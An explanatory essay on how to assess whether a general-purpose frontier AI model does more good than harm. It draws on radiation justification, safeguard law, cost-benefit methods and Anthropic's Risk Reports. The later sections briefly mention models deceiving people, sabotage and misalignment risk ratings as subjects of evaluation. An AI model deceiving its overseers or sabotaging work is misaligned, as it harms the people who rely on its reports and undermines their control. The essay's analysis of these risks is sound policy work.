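# Assessing the Net Societal Benefit of a General-Purpose Frontier Model

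## What the net-benefit test asks, and how it differs from costing a safeguard

Assessing the net societal benefit of an AI model means judging whether people as a whole are better or worse off because someone built and deployed it. This matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Well-known families include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company trains a very large neural network on text, images and code, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The company then sells access through an app or a programming interface or, in some cases, publishes the model for anyone to download.

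A general-purpose model can debug a payroll system, explain a biopsy report, draft a complaint to a landlord and help write a phishing email. The developer sets a price and some rules and trains the model to refuse certain requests, but customers, including companies that build their own products on the model, choose almost all of its uses. Before release, the developer therefore doesn't know most of what people will do with the model and can't list all the good uses or all the bad ones.

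The net-benefit test is whether a practice does more good than harm, compared with not doing it. Here the practice is the whole activity of training a model, running it and letting people use it. Much work on AI safety assumes that a company will build the next model, and concerns how to reduce the danger. The safeguard test also takes the practice as given, and is the narrower test of whether one further protective measure is worth its cost. People easily confuse the two tests because both involve weighing benefits against drawbacks, and they can mistake a good record on safeguards for proof that the whole practice is worthwhile. Both tests were developed outside AI, the net-benefit test in radiation protection and the safeguard test in workplace safety law.

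The clearest statement of the net-benefit test is the justification principle of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations are the basis for radiation rules in Britain and other countries. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), or Publication 103, kept the three principles of justification, optimisation of protection, and limits on individual doses. Justification means that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should "do more good than harm", according to the paragraphs reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*. This judgment covers all the costs, benefits and other risks of the activity, and radiation may be a small part of the total. The net benefit only has to be positive, because the Commission considers finding the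 best available alternative to be beyond the job of radiation authorities. Optimisation, which means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, applies only to activities that have already been justified.

The test for whether an employer must adopt a safeguard comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a Court of Appeal case brought by the widow of a miner killed when a stretch of underground roadway collapsed. The Board maintained, as the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts, that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, and the judges had to decide what precautions were "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace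 safety regulator, based its guidance for inspectors on that ruling. Under the guidance, an employer may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The test does not require anyone to show that the coal was worth mining.

### The two tests as formulas

Let B stand for the total benefit of a practice, H for its expected harm and C for its cost, including the cost of its safeguards. Each is a difference from the baseline, the situation with which one compares the practice. The practice passes the net-benefit test if

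B − H − C > 0

For a single safeguard, let c be its cost, h the harm it prevents and d the disproportion factor. The operator must install the safeguard unless

c > d × h

The second formula is close to the wording of HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, under which a measure is not worth doing if its costs divided by its benefits exceed the disproportion factor, d. The size of d is a matter of judgement. HSE has no algorithm for it and holds only that it starts above 1 and rises with the risk. For the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The checklist treats a factor above 10 as unlikely.

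The first formula is more of a reconstruction. The ICRP does not tell anyone to express everything in money, and the UK government (2019) accepts in *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* that the comparison will usually be subjective, because the existing methods of pricing a radiation dose are not universally accepted. The ICRP's *Application of the Principle of Justification* (2023) describes a task group that was still trying to clarify what doing more good than harm means in society today and on what basis to judge it. So the formula is useful for keeping track of which quantities matter, but it does not supply their values.

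The harm in both formulas is an expected value, which is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. HSE's checklist gives the example of an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At HSE's 2003 valuations (£1,336,800 for a death, £300 for a slight injury), that harm comes to about £37.1 million. The chance of the explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the expected harm is £37.1 million × 1/100,000 × 25, or roughly £9,300. This is small relative to the harm of an explosion because an explosion is so unlikely. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk entirely, ignoring inflation and any discounting of the future. That figure would be the same whatever the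 plant made, because the calculation doesn't include the value of its products.

A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how much a model benefits society. Suppose a translator would pay up to £40 a month for a model, the subscription costs £20, and serving that customer costs the developer £5. The translator gains £20 of consumer surplus, the value a user gets from a product beyond what they pay for it. The developer gains £15. Society gains £35, which is the £40 of value minus the £5 cost of serving the translator; the £20 price only moves money from the translator to the developer. For someone on a free plan, all the value is consumer surplus, which the developer's revenue doesn't include.

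The net-benefit test also counts spillovers, the benefits and harms that fall on people who neither sell nor buy the product. When a volunteer uses the model to fix a flaw in free software, everyone who runs the software gains. A pensioner who was never a customer can lose her savings if a fraudster uses the model to write convincing fake letters from her bank.

### A worked comparison

A hypothetical model yields £10 billion of benefit a year, after training and running costs, and £12 billion of expected harm. Its developer is considering two safeguards. Safeguard 1 costs £0.5 billion a year and prevents £1 billion of harm, so the developer must install it even at a factor of 1. Safeguard 2 costs £30 billion and prevents £2 billion. Its cost is 15 times the harm it prevents, so at a factor of 10 the developer may refuse it.

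With safeguard 1 in place, harm falls to £11 billion and the safeguard itself costs £0.5 billion. The net result is 10 − 11 − 0.5, or minus £1.5 billion a year, so the practice fails the net-benefit test even with every required safeguard in place.

Suppose a second model has the same harms and the same two safeguards available, but its benefit is £100 billion, and its developer leaves out safeguard 1 to save money.

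| £ billion a year | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 | 100 |
| Expected harm before safeguards | 12 | 12 |
| Safeguard 1 | installed | left out |
| Expected harm remaining | 11 | 12 |
| Cost of safeguards | 0.5 | 0 |
| Net benefit | −1.5 | +88 |
| Safeguard test | met | breached |
| Net-benefit test | fails | passes |

A regulator that applied only the safeguard test would clear the first developer and penalise the second. If it applied only the net-benefit test, it would stop the first developer but take no action against the second, even though adding safeguard 1 would raise the second model's net benefit from £88 billion to £88.5 billion.

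### Why the results come apart

Adding a safeguard that reduces harm by h and raises cost by c changes net benefit from B − H − C to B − (H − h) − (C + c), a difference of h − c. Total benefit, B, is the same with or without the safeguard, so whether the safeguard is worth having depends only on h and c, even though the net-benefit test depends on the totals B, H and C.

Under HSE's guidance, decisions about safeguards don't turn into decisions about the overall worth of an undertaking. An employer can't argue that a safeguard would make the project unviable, because financial viability is not a legitimate factor in assessing cost. Nor can HSE stop an undertaking by rejecting a design that is essential to it. HSE can only ask how to reduce that design's risks, though it expects such cases to be rare because most businesses have several ways to do what they do. Someone else decides whether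 the undertaking should exist. For new uses of radiation in Britain, a minister decides, and the UK government bars any minister concerned with promoting a practice from deciding whether it is justified. The nearest counterpart in AI is a written determination by the developer itself.

B cancels only if the safeguard doesn't change the benefits, and for AI models it often will. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses will also block some legitimate ones from nurses and biology students. In a safeguard calculation, HSE counts only the costs that the duty holder bears, including its own lost production, whereas the net-benefit test counts everyone's losses, including the public's. Suppose the filter costs the developer £0.5 billion, prevents £1 billion of harm, and deprives legitimate users of £3 billion of value. The filter is required under HSE's accounting, even though it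 leaves society £2.5 billion worse off by the net-benefit formula.

The disproportion factor is another, deliberate source of divergence. HSE describes it as a bias on the side of safety that also partly compensates for imprecise estimates. Safeguard 2 prevents £2 billion of harm, so at a factor of 10 the developer has to install it if it costs £20 billion or less, even though it costs more than it saves at any price above £2 billion. If the safeguard cost £20 billion, a practice worth £10 billion a year without it would be worth minus £8 billion with it.

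Britain's nuclear industry has a current complaint like the one in this invented example. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, found that the duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" had sometimes steadily raised requirements, with operators paying for negligible gains in safety. An expensive ventilation change to one reactor design cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The Taskforce recommended replacing gross disproportion with plain proportionality. This had some legal support. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites a 2011 Supreme Court case, Baker v Quantum, in which gross disproportion was called "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. (Nail's law firm had argued for the change and proposed much the same test.) Lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding.

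In March 2026, the UK government responded in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that it would define gross disproportion in legislation for the nuclear industry while maintaining the level of protection, and that it aimed to finish by the end of the year. Progress on the wider package has been slow. The Centre for British Progress found that by the end of September some key clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late (reported in Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*).

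Part of this reform would blur the line between the two tests. One factor on the Taskforce's list is whether a measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place", which brings the value of the whole activity into the costing of a single safeguard. The government also plans to let the nuclear regulator consider climate, growth and national security, which it can't do at present. This is understandable, because by the Taskforce's figures one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a station under construction in Somerset, could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year, and no regulator may count that when deciding on a filter or a ramp. If delay over the ramp keeps the reactor offline, a full account of the ramp's effects should include the lost electricity. But the value of nuclear power is no reason to leave out a cheap filter that delays nothing. Similarly, a developer may argue that its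 model could help to cure diseases. That is a reason to build the model, but it is a reason to omit a safeguard only so far as the safeguard would delay or prevent the cures.

The baselines differ too. For a safeguard, HSE compares each option with the present situation or, where the plant doesn't exist yet, with a design already known to be reasonably practicable, such as current good practice. In either case, both sides of the comparison include the activity. The net-benefit test compares the practice with a world in which it does not happen. For AI, people disagree about whether that world has no AI, older models, or a rival's equivalent. Under British radiation law, the UK government tells applicants that they need not compare the practice with other ways of getting the same benefit. Alternatives can be considered later, because new and important evidence about another technique with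 the same purpose is grounds for asking ministers to review an old decision.

### What is under judgement

"The practice" could mean frontier AI technology as a whole, one developer's programme of successive models, a single model, or a single use of a model. The net-benefit test can give a different result for each.

Radiation regulators faced this problem early, and their rule is to judge classes of use. A class can be as broad as industrial radiography, the use of X-rays or radioactive sources to inspect things like welds, provided that the uses inside it have broadly similar benefits and harms. The UK government thinks nuclear power generation as a whole is probably too broad a class, because reactor designs can differ substantially, so ministers may have to decide design by design. Classes can't be too narrow either. Waste and decommissioning are inevitable consequences of running a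 reactor, so they must be judged together with it. In medicine, a practitioner must also justify each patient's exposure.

A frontier model fits this scheme badly because its uses are so dissimilar. Take the first invented model again, before any safeguards, with £10 billion of benefit and £12 billion of harm, for a net harm of £2 billion. Suppose that probing computer systems for weaknesses accounts for £1 billion of the benefit, from people securing their own systems, and £9 billion of the harm, from people breaking into others'. The remaining uses have £9 billion of benefit and £3 billion of harm, for a net benefit of £6 billion. British ministers can attach conditions that narrow a class of practice, so the obvious course would be to approve the model for everything except probing. This works only if the developer can separate the uses, and finding a flaw in a stranger's server takes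 largely the same skill as finding one in your own code. If the developer can't separate them, the good and bad uses have to be judged together.

Assessing a whole programme or group of models, rather than a single model, can reverse the answer again. A model with a net benefit of £2 billion a year may fund and supply the research for a successor with a net effect of minus £5 billion, in which case the model passes the test but the programme fails. Or suppose five developers offer models of about equal ability. If one withdraws, its customers move to the other four, so each model adds little good or harm beyond what the others would do anyway, and each may pass by a small margin. The five together could still be doing enormous good or damage, which none of the five separate assessments would show.

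The result also depends on when the test is applied, because money already spent is not counted. Say a model costs £3 billion to train and will then do £2 billion more good than harm over its life. Before training, the plan to train and release it fails the test by £1 billion. Once the £3 billion has been spent, releasing the model passes by £2 billion. ICRPaedia's *Justification* covers both introducing an activity and continuing one, so the test can legitimately be applied at either point. But an AI developer that first applies it when the finished model is ready for release is no longer judging whether to train the model. The UK government advises applicants for a new radiation practice to apply as early as they can, before they have spent significant sums.

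## The view that benefits and harms should be added up in money

Supporters of formal cost-benefit analysis want to put a monetary value on every term in the net-benefit formula. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), cost-benefit analysis has been central to US federal rulemaking since 1981. A White House office reviews the analysis behind every significant rule before approving it. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the government should require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks.

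Anyone who releases a powerful model, or decides not to, is acting on some view of how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, but normally nobody has to state that view. In a cost-benefit analysis, the developer has to write down estimates, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic. A virologist who thinks the chance is 1 in 100 can then object to that number and work out how much using 1 in 100 would change the result.

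Forgone benefits also count as losses. Suppose a year's delay to a model postpones a drug that would have saved 1,000 people. Those deaths count as much as 1,000 deaths caused by the model, even though nobody will ever know who the victims were. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who relies on this reasoning when he argues that regulating AI because of existential risk would hold up progress that brings extraordinary benefits. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues more cautiously in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating the worst case can be a mistake if it also eliminates large benefits or potential "miracles".

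A common unit also limits special pleading, because each side has to compare its favourite item with everyone else's. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) was asked whether adding guardrails to AI would mean losing the bet the US economy has placed on it. He answered that Americans should get more comfortable with losing that bet. The investment amounts to a year or two of economic growth, whereas he thinks the possible gains and losses from very powerful AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. He didn't publish a calculation for the larger figures, so they indicate only the rough scale he has in mind.

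The judge and law professor Richard Posner applied the method to asteroid strikes, a particle-accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He set aside superintelligent machines, judging them to be decades of scientific work away. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner considers the method useful even if the estimates are "only wide bounds or slightly informed speculation".

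### The steps

An analyst first chooses a baseline. For a new model, this might be a world in which customers keep using last year's models, so that only the improvement over those models counts.

The next step is to list the effects on everyone, such as hours saved, illnesses caught earlier, money lost to fraud, and a higher chance of a pandemic. For frontier AI, the list will have gaps. *Dark Speculation* (2025) says that many of the potential harms have neither happened nor been imagined, and proposes that analysts systematically construct hypothetical disasters as a starting point for the quantitative work.

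Where there are no records to base a probability on, analysts can break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each one. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any year that some group tries to release a dangerous virus, and that an attempt has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic without the model and a 2% chance with it. The model then adds 10% × 1%, or 0.1 percentage points, to the yearly chance of a pandemic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes research that does this for cyberattacks by splitting each attack into a sequence of events, setting a baseline without AI and combining the estimates. Researchers have built nine risk models this way.

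Pricing comes fourth, and the price of a benefit is the most people would give up to have it, known as their willingness to pay. The same idea covers risks to life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That sum, called the value of a statistical life, summarises what people will pay to reduce small risks. It doesn't mean that anyone would accept $10 million to be killed.

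In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers used the value of a statistical life to estimate the cost of COVID-19 in the United States. They noted that US environmental and health policy assumes about $10 million per life, but chose a more conservative $7 million. They expected 625,000 deaths, which comes to $4.4 trillion. Lost output, long-term illness and poor mental health brought the total to just over $16 trillion, or about 90% of a year's US economic output.

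Analysts then discount future effects, because a dollar today can be invested and grow. $100 billion of harm 50 years from now counts as about $23 billion today at a rate of 3% a year, or about $61 billion at 1%. The choice of rate matters most for harms that last, and LawAI, a legal research institute, has urged the US government to lower the rate to zero for irreversible effects.

The last step is to change the inputs and see how much the estimate changes. At $10 million per life, Cutler and Summers's figure for deaths would rise by $1.9 trillion. Two years later, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recalculated the whole estimate in *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022). The table compares the two estimates.

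| US cost of COVID-19, $ trillion | Cutler and Summers | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 7.6 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Relief spending and the taxes to pay for it | not counted | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Lost education | not counted | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Deaths | 4.4 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Long-term illness | 2.6 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Mental health | 1.6 | 2.3 to 6.3 |
| Total | 16.1 | 10 to 22 |

IFP's central figure was still about $16 trillion, but only because the corrections happened to offset one another. The economy recovered much faster than the 2020 forecast, while more people died and mental health suffered more. IFP could find and replace each mistaken item, which is good evidence that the method exposes assumptions. The result is less reassuring about accuracy, because the main item was wrong by a factor of three or more even though both estimates were made after the disaster had begun, in a country with excellent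 statistics. IFP also left out effects it couldn't price, such as exhausted health workers and lost social trust, so the sum counts them as zero.

### Winners, losers and the compensation rule

Almost any widely used model will make some people worse off. Economists usually handle this with the compensation rule, or Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Suppose cheap machine translation is worth $5 billion a year to the people who use it and costs professional translators $2 billion. The users could pay the translators $2 billion and keep $3 billion, so the analyst records a net gain of $3 billion, even if the users pay nothing.

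Defenders of the rule reply that no large change would ever pass if every loser had a veto, and that governments can redistribute the gains through taxes and benefits. That is a reasonable answer where governments do redistribute them. Wolfers expects most of the gains from AI to go to whoever owns the scarce inputs if markets are left alone, and he thinks how to share them is an ethical question on which economists have no special authority. The rule's second weakness is that it measures benefits by willingness to pay. A rich person will usually pay more than a poor one for the same benefit, so an unadjusted total gives the rich person's wishes more weight. An analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar, but economics alone can't determine how much more.

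Someone who dies in a pandemic also cannot be compensated. The method avoids this problem by pricing the small risk each person bears beforehand, as with the $100 payments above. Pricing the risk does not determine whether it is fair to impose it on people who never agreed to it.

### Break-even analysis

The benefits of a general-purpose model are often harder to estimate than one particular harm. Break-even analysis makes use of this by working out how large the unknown benefit would have to be. Let L be the cost of a disaster and Δp the amount by which the model raises its yearly probability. The model must bring in at least

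Δp × L

a year, after its running costs and its other harms, to be worth having.

If a model raises the yearly chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is $16 billion a year. The model is a net benefit only if its benefits exceed that amount, excluding those its users would have got from an older model. If it has 100 million American users, its benefits must average more than $160 a year per user, including benefits to other people. Analysts can check that figure against estimates of consumer surplus and productivity.

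Nobody knows the 0.1 to within a factor of ten, however. If the true increase is 0.01 percentage points, the required benefit is only $1.6 billion, or $16 a user. If it is 1 percentage point, the model must deliver $160 billion, or $1,600 a user. The cost of the pandemic matters much less. Across IFP's whole range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion, the required benefit at 0.1 percentage points moves only between $10 billion and $22 billion. (All of these figures cover harm in the United States alone, so a worldwide calculation would need a larger loss as well as the benefits to users elsewhere.)

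Using only the middle estimate would be a mistake, because it can greatly understate the expected loss. If the three probabilities are equally likely, their average is 0.37 percentage points and the expected loss is about $59 billion a year, nearly four times the middle figure. Almost all of that loss comes from the highest estimate. An analyst who wants an expected value therefore has to take the pessimistic estimates seriously, even when most experts think they are too high.

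Sometimes the range doesn't matter. Sunstein imagines a new technology, perhaps a use of AI, with costs of $500 million and benefits between $600 million and $500 billion. Nobody can say which benefit is likelier, but a ban would be a bad idea because even the lowest exceeds the cost. Break-even analysis fails in another of his cases, where costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion and nobody can assign probabilities. The pandemic example lies between these two cases. If the model's benefits are between $20 billion and $100 billion a year, it passes at the two lower probabilities and fails at the highest.

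The same calculation can be used to find the break-even probability. A model worth $40 billion a year breaks even at an increase of 0.25 percentage points, so its developer needs to show only that the real increase is smaller. Posner called his version inverse cost-benefit analysis, and it worked best on asteroids. About $4 million a year was spent on assessing and avoiding asteroid strikes. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life. Dividing the annual spending by that loss gives an implied probability of about 1 in 800 million a year, whereas the estimated chance of such a strike was about 1 in 250,000. The gap was so wide that Posner could conclude from rough numbers that spending was too low. Parson found this persuasive, but pointed out that the ratio doesn't show whether further spending would reduce the risk. If nothing can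 reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero.

In October 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied similar reasoning to AI, exploring what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also published by RAND, uses four scenarios to explore how the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption could affect the net benefits of AI. Both works are about policy or competition between nations and firms, and neither tests whether one developer should release one model.

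### The objection of false precision

Critics say that a figure such as $16 billion looks like a measurement when it is mostly a guess. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. They consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and to public goods and harms that are hard to quantify.

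Posner's cost-benefit analysis of a particle collider shows how serious the problem can be. Some people had worried that the collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might start a chain reaction that destroyed the Earth. Parson reports that Posner valued the collider at a net $400 million before counting this risk, assuming benefits of $250 million a year. Posner put the cost of destroying the Earth at $600 trillion and the probability at 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years, after discounting, this came to an expected loss of about $500 million, which left the collider with a net loss of about $100 million.

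Other defensible inputs reverse the result. Scientists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had estimated the probability at no more than 1 in 500 million a year. With their figure, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider passes easily. But Posner had also cut the value of a life to $50,000 for very improbable dangers, and Parson found none of his arguments for doing so persuasive. A conventional value would make the loss 40 to 100 times larger, and at Posner's own probability the collider would then fail by tens of billions of dollars. Parson concluded that numbers so easily changed were unlikely to settle the decision, and that people might construct them afterwards to justify what they had already decided. According to the Center for Effective Government, Posner himself recognised the difficulty of unknowable probabilities and incalculable benefits.

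Supporters of the method have a good but partial reply. The analyst can report a range, as IFP did, and name the input that decides the answer. Leaving the number out doesn't remove the uncertainty. A developer that releases a model worth $40 billion a year is acting as if the added risk of a pandemic were below 0.25 percentage points, even if nobody there has calculated it. Farber (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, using runaway AI as one of his examples, that analysts may badly bias the result if they drop a catastrophe because they can't quantify it. Even Parson thought Posner's exercise was a useful discipline, because it made people ask what the collider was for.

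But a probability inferred from someone's behaviour may not reflect any estimate they actually made. Sunstein remarks that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors. Although he is one of the best-known advocates of cost-benefit analysis, he doesn't think it can decide every case. He defends the concept of Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can identify the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. He thinks that pure cases are rare and that regulators can usually give at least a range. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* replies to writers who cite him against precautionary AI regulation by pointing out that he accepts a large margin of safety when regulators can't give a range and the possible harm is catastrophic.

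Valuing disasters one at a time causes a further problem that better probability estimates wouldn't fix. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost. Roughly, what people will pay to prevent a pandemic depends on what they are already paying to prevent other catastrophes. An analyst who prices a model's effects on pandemics, cyberattacks and war separately therefore can't simply add up the three results.

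### Multi-criteria analysis and robust decision making

Ziosi and colleagues describe several ways of choosing between options such as releasing, delaying or restricting a model. Besides cost-benefit analysis, these include multi-criteria decision analysis and robust decision making. They found that the suitability of all these methods for frontier AI is "largely untested" and depends heavily on context.

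In multi-criteria analysis, people score each option on several criteria without converting them into money, then weight the criteria. The method suits effects such as loss of privacy, which people may be unwilling to price. Suppose a panel compares open release with access for vetted users only. It scores open release 9 out of 10 for usefulness, 3 for safety and 8 for fair access, and scores vetted access 7, 8 and 4. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, open release wins by 7.0 to 6.7. If the panel swaps the weights on usefulness and safety, vetted access wins by 6.9 to 5.8. An economist will object that the weights function as prices, since they fix how much safety the panel would trade for usefulness. That seems right, although a panel can argue about weights without agreeing on what a life is worth in dollars.

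Robust decision making, a method widely used in climate and disaster planning, deals more directly with uncertain probabilities. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success, looking for one that does acceptably well in most of them. For a simple example with net benefit as the only measure, suppose open release is worth $40 billion a year before counting pandemic risk, vetted access is worth $30 billion, and vetting removes nine-tenths of the added risk.

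| Net benefit, $ billion a year | Open release adds 0.01 points of risk | Adds 0.1 points | Adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 38.4 | 24.0 | −120.0 |
| Vetted access | 29.8 | 28.4 | 14.0 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Open release is best in the first future and disastrous in the third. Vetted access yields $8.6 billion a year less than open release in the first, but its net benefit is positive in all three, so a cautious analyst can recommend it without deciding which future is likeliest. The recommendation still depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the vetting fails completely and the model raises the risk by a full percentage point, vetted access loses $130 billion a year, so the analyst has to judge whether that future is plausible enough to include.

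## The view that developers should give a reasoned judgement

A developer can also weigh benefits against risks in words. It describes the good its models do and the harm they might do, decides whether the benefits justify the risks, and publishes its reasons so that outsiders can dispute them. This avoids the problem with Posner's collider calculation, because nobody has to make up a probability that the world will end. British ministers already judge new uses of radiation in much this way, but an AI developer is judging a product it sells.

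The most developed example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3 in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised safeguards that would reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in version 3, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It now promises to publish regular Risk Reports, which must explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks.

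### What Anthropic must write, and who approves it

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the models the company has released, plus any internal model that might pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones through automated research or misalignment (acting on aims its developers didn't intend). Each report must contain a risk-benefit determination, which the policy describes in one sentence. The company will explain "whether, and if so why," it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified.

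The rules on evidence are much more detailed, and all of them concern risk. Anthropic has to document how it chose the threats to assess, how each one might cause harm, the results of its model tests, and how well its safeguards work. It has no similar duty to document benefits. An outsider can therefore examine the company's tests of whether its models can help with biological weapons, but may find no comparable evidence about benefits.

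Anthropic must provide a separate benefits analysis only if it has concluded that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and is defending its decision to go ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to that risk. It must then describe the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier. It must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

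This is a sensible way to save effort. When the expected harm is tiny, almost any benefit will exceed it, so a long inquiry into benefits would be wasted. But the company has to examine benefits closely only after it has rated the danger as high, so if it mistakenly rates the danger as low, it doesn't have to do that analysis either.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. If the argument that the added risk is relatively small plays a major role, both must explicitly approve the report.

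The Trust can ask for an outside review of any report. Otherwise a full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the published version leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and must know about testing for dangerous capabilities. They comment on the quality of the reasoning, any key claims they disagree with, and how to reduce the risks further. A reviewer could dispute the claimed benefits in these comments, but Anthropic doesn't have to choose anyone with experience of measuring benefits.

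### What the February report counted

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* was the first under the new policy. It covers the company's activities as a whole but focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then its most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks from sabotage by its models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of these weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. About four of the report's more than one hundred pages cover benefits.

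Some of those benefits come from the extra effort Anthropic puts into especially useful applications. It gives non-profit organisations discounts of 70% to 75%. More than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors, which link Claude to sources such as scientific literature, in the previous 28 days. Anthropic also counted its work on making safety practices cheaper, so that rivals might copy them and legislators might see they are practical. One example is Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. Finally, it counted its efforts to inform the world about AI by publishing test results and research on how models can deceive people, and by advising policymakers on subjects such as export controls.

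Anthropic did not calculate a total, but it concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to carry out "potentially beneficial activities". In effect, the benefit it claimed was largely option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It added that it did not want to stay at the frontier whatever the consequences.

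Most of these benefits come from Anthropic's being a leading AI company, and few come from people using Claude. Anthropic didn't include, for example, the time a payroll clerk saves by using the model, or the help it gives a patient in understanding a biopsy report. It explained that it was counting its "differential impacts", beyond those of the industry as a whole. There is a good case for this, since most Claude users could switch to GPT or Gemini and lose only the difference in quality.

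The harms should be treated the same way. Anthropic assessed both the risk its systems add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, but it didn't specify which it weighed against the benefits. It also conceded that it may be speeding up less careful developers, and called this a caveat that was difficult to analyse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the fuller argument for counting this way. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and others adopt them to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that after a few such messages the other companies take much more interest in that practice. If he is right, Anthropic's presence could lower the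 risk from every developer's models, which might be worth far more than the convenience of its own product.

But this is one executive's account of his own recruiting, and it doesn't show how much the copied practices reduced the danger. The February report describes several of Anthropic's methods as widely used, but it doesn't estimate what difference they made either.

Anthropic records what people do with Claude in a separate document, its *2026 Public Benefit Report*. The report describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, when it had previously needed up to a day. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that a team built with Claude from clinic registers revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Most people would expect the net-benefit test to include benefits like these. Anthropic collected these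 examples to show progress towards its charter, so readers have to put the two documents together themselves. They would then need to know what the Africa office would have done with another company's model.

### The August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. By then the company had much stronger models and had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. The conclusion about benefits stayed the same, although Anthropic said this could change, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

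| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main models assessed for misalignment | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 |
| Risk of sabotage or misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
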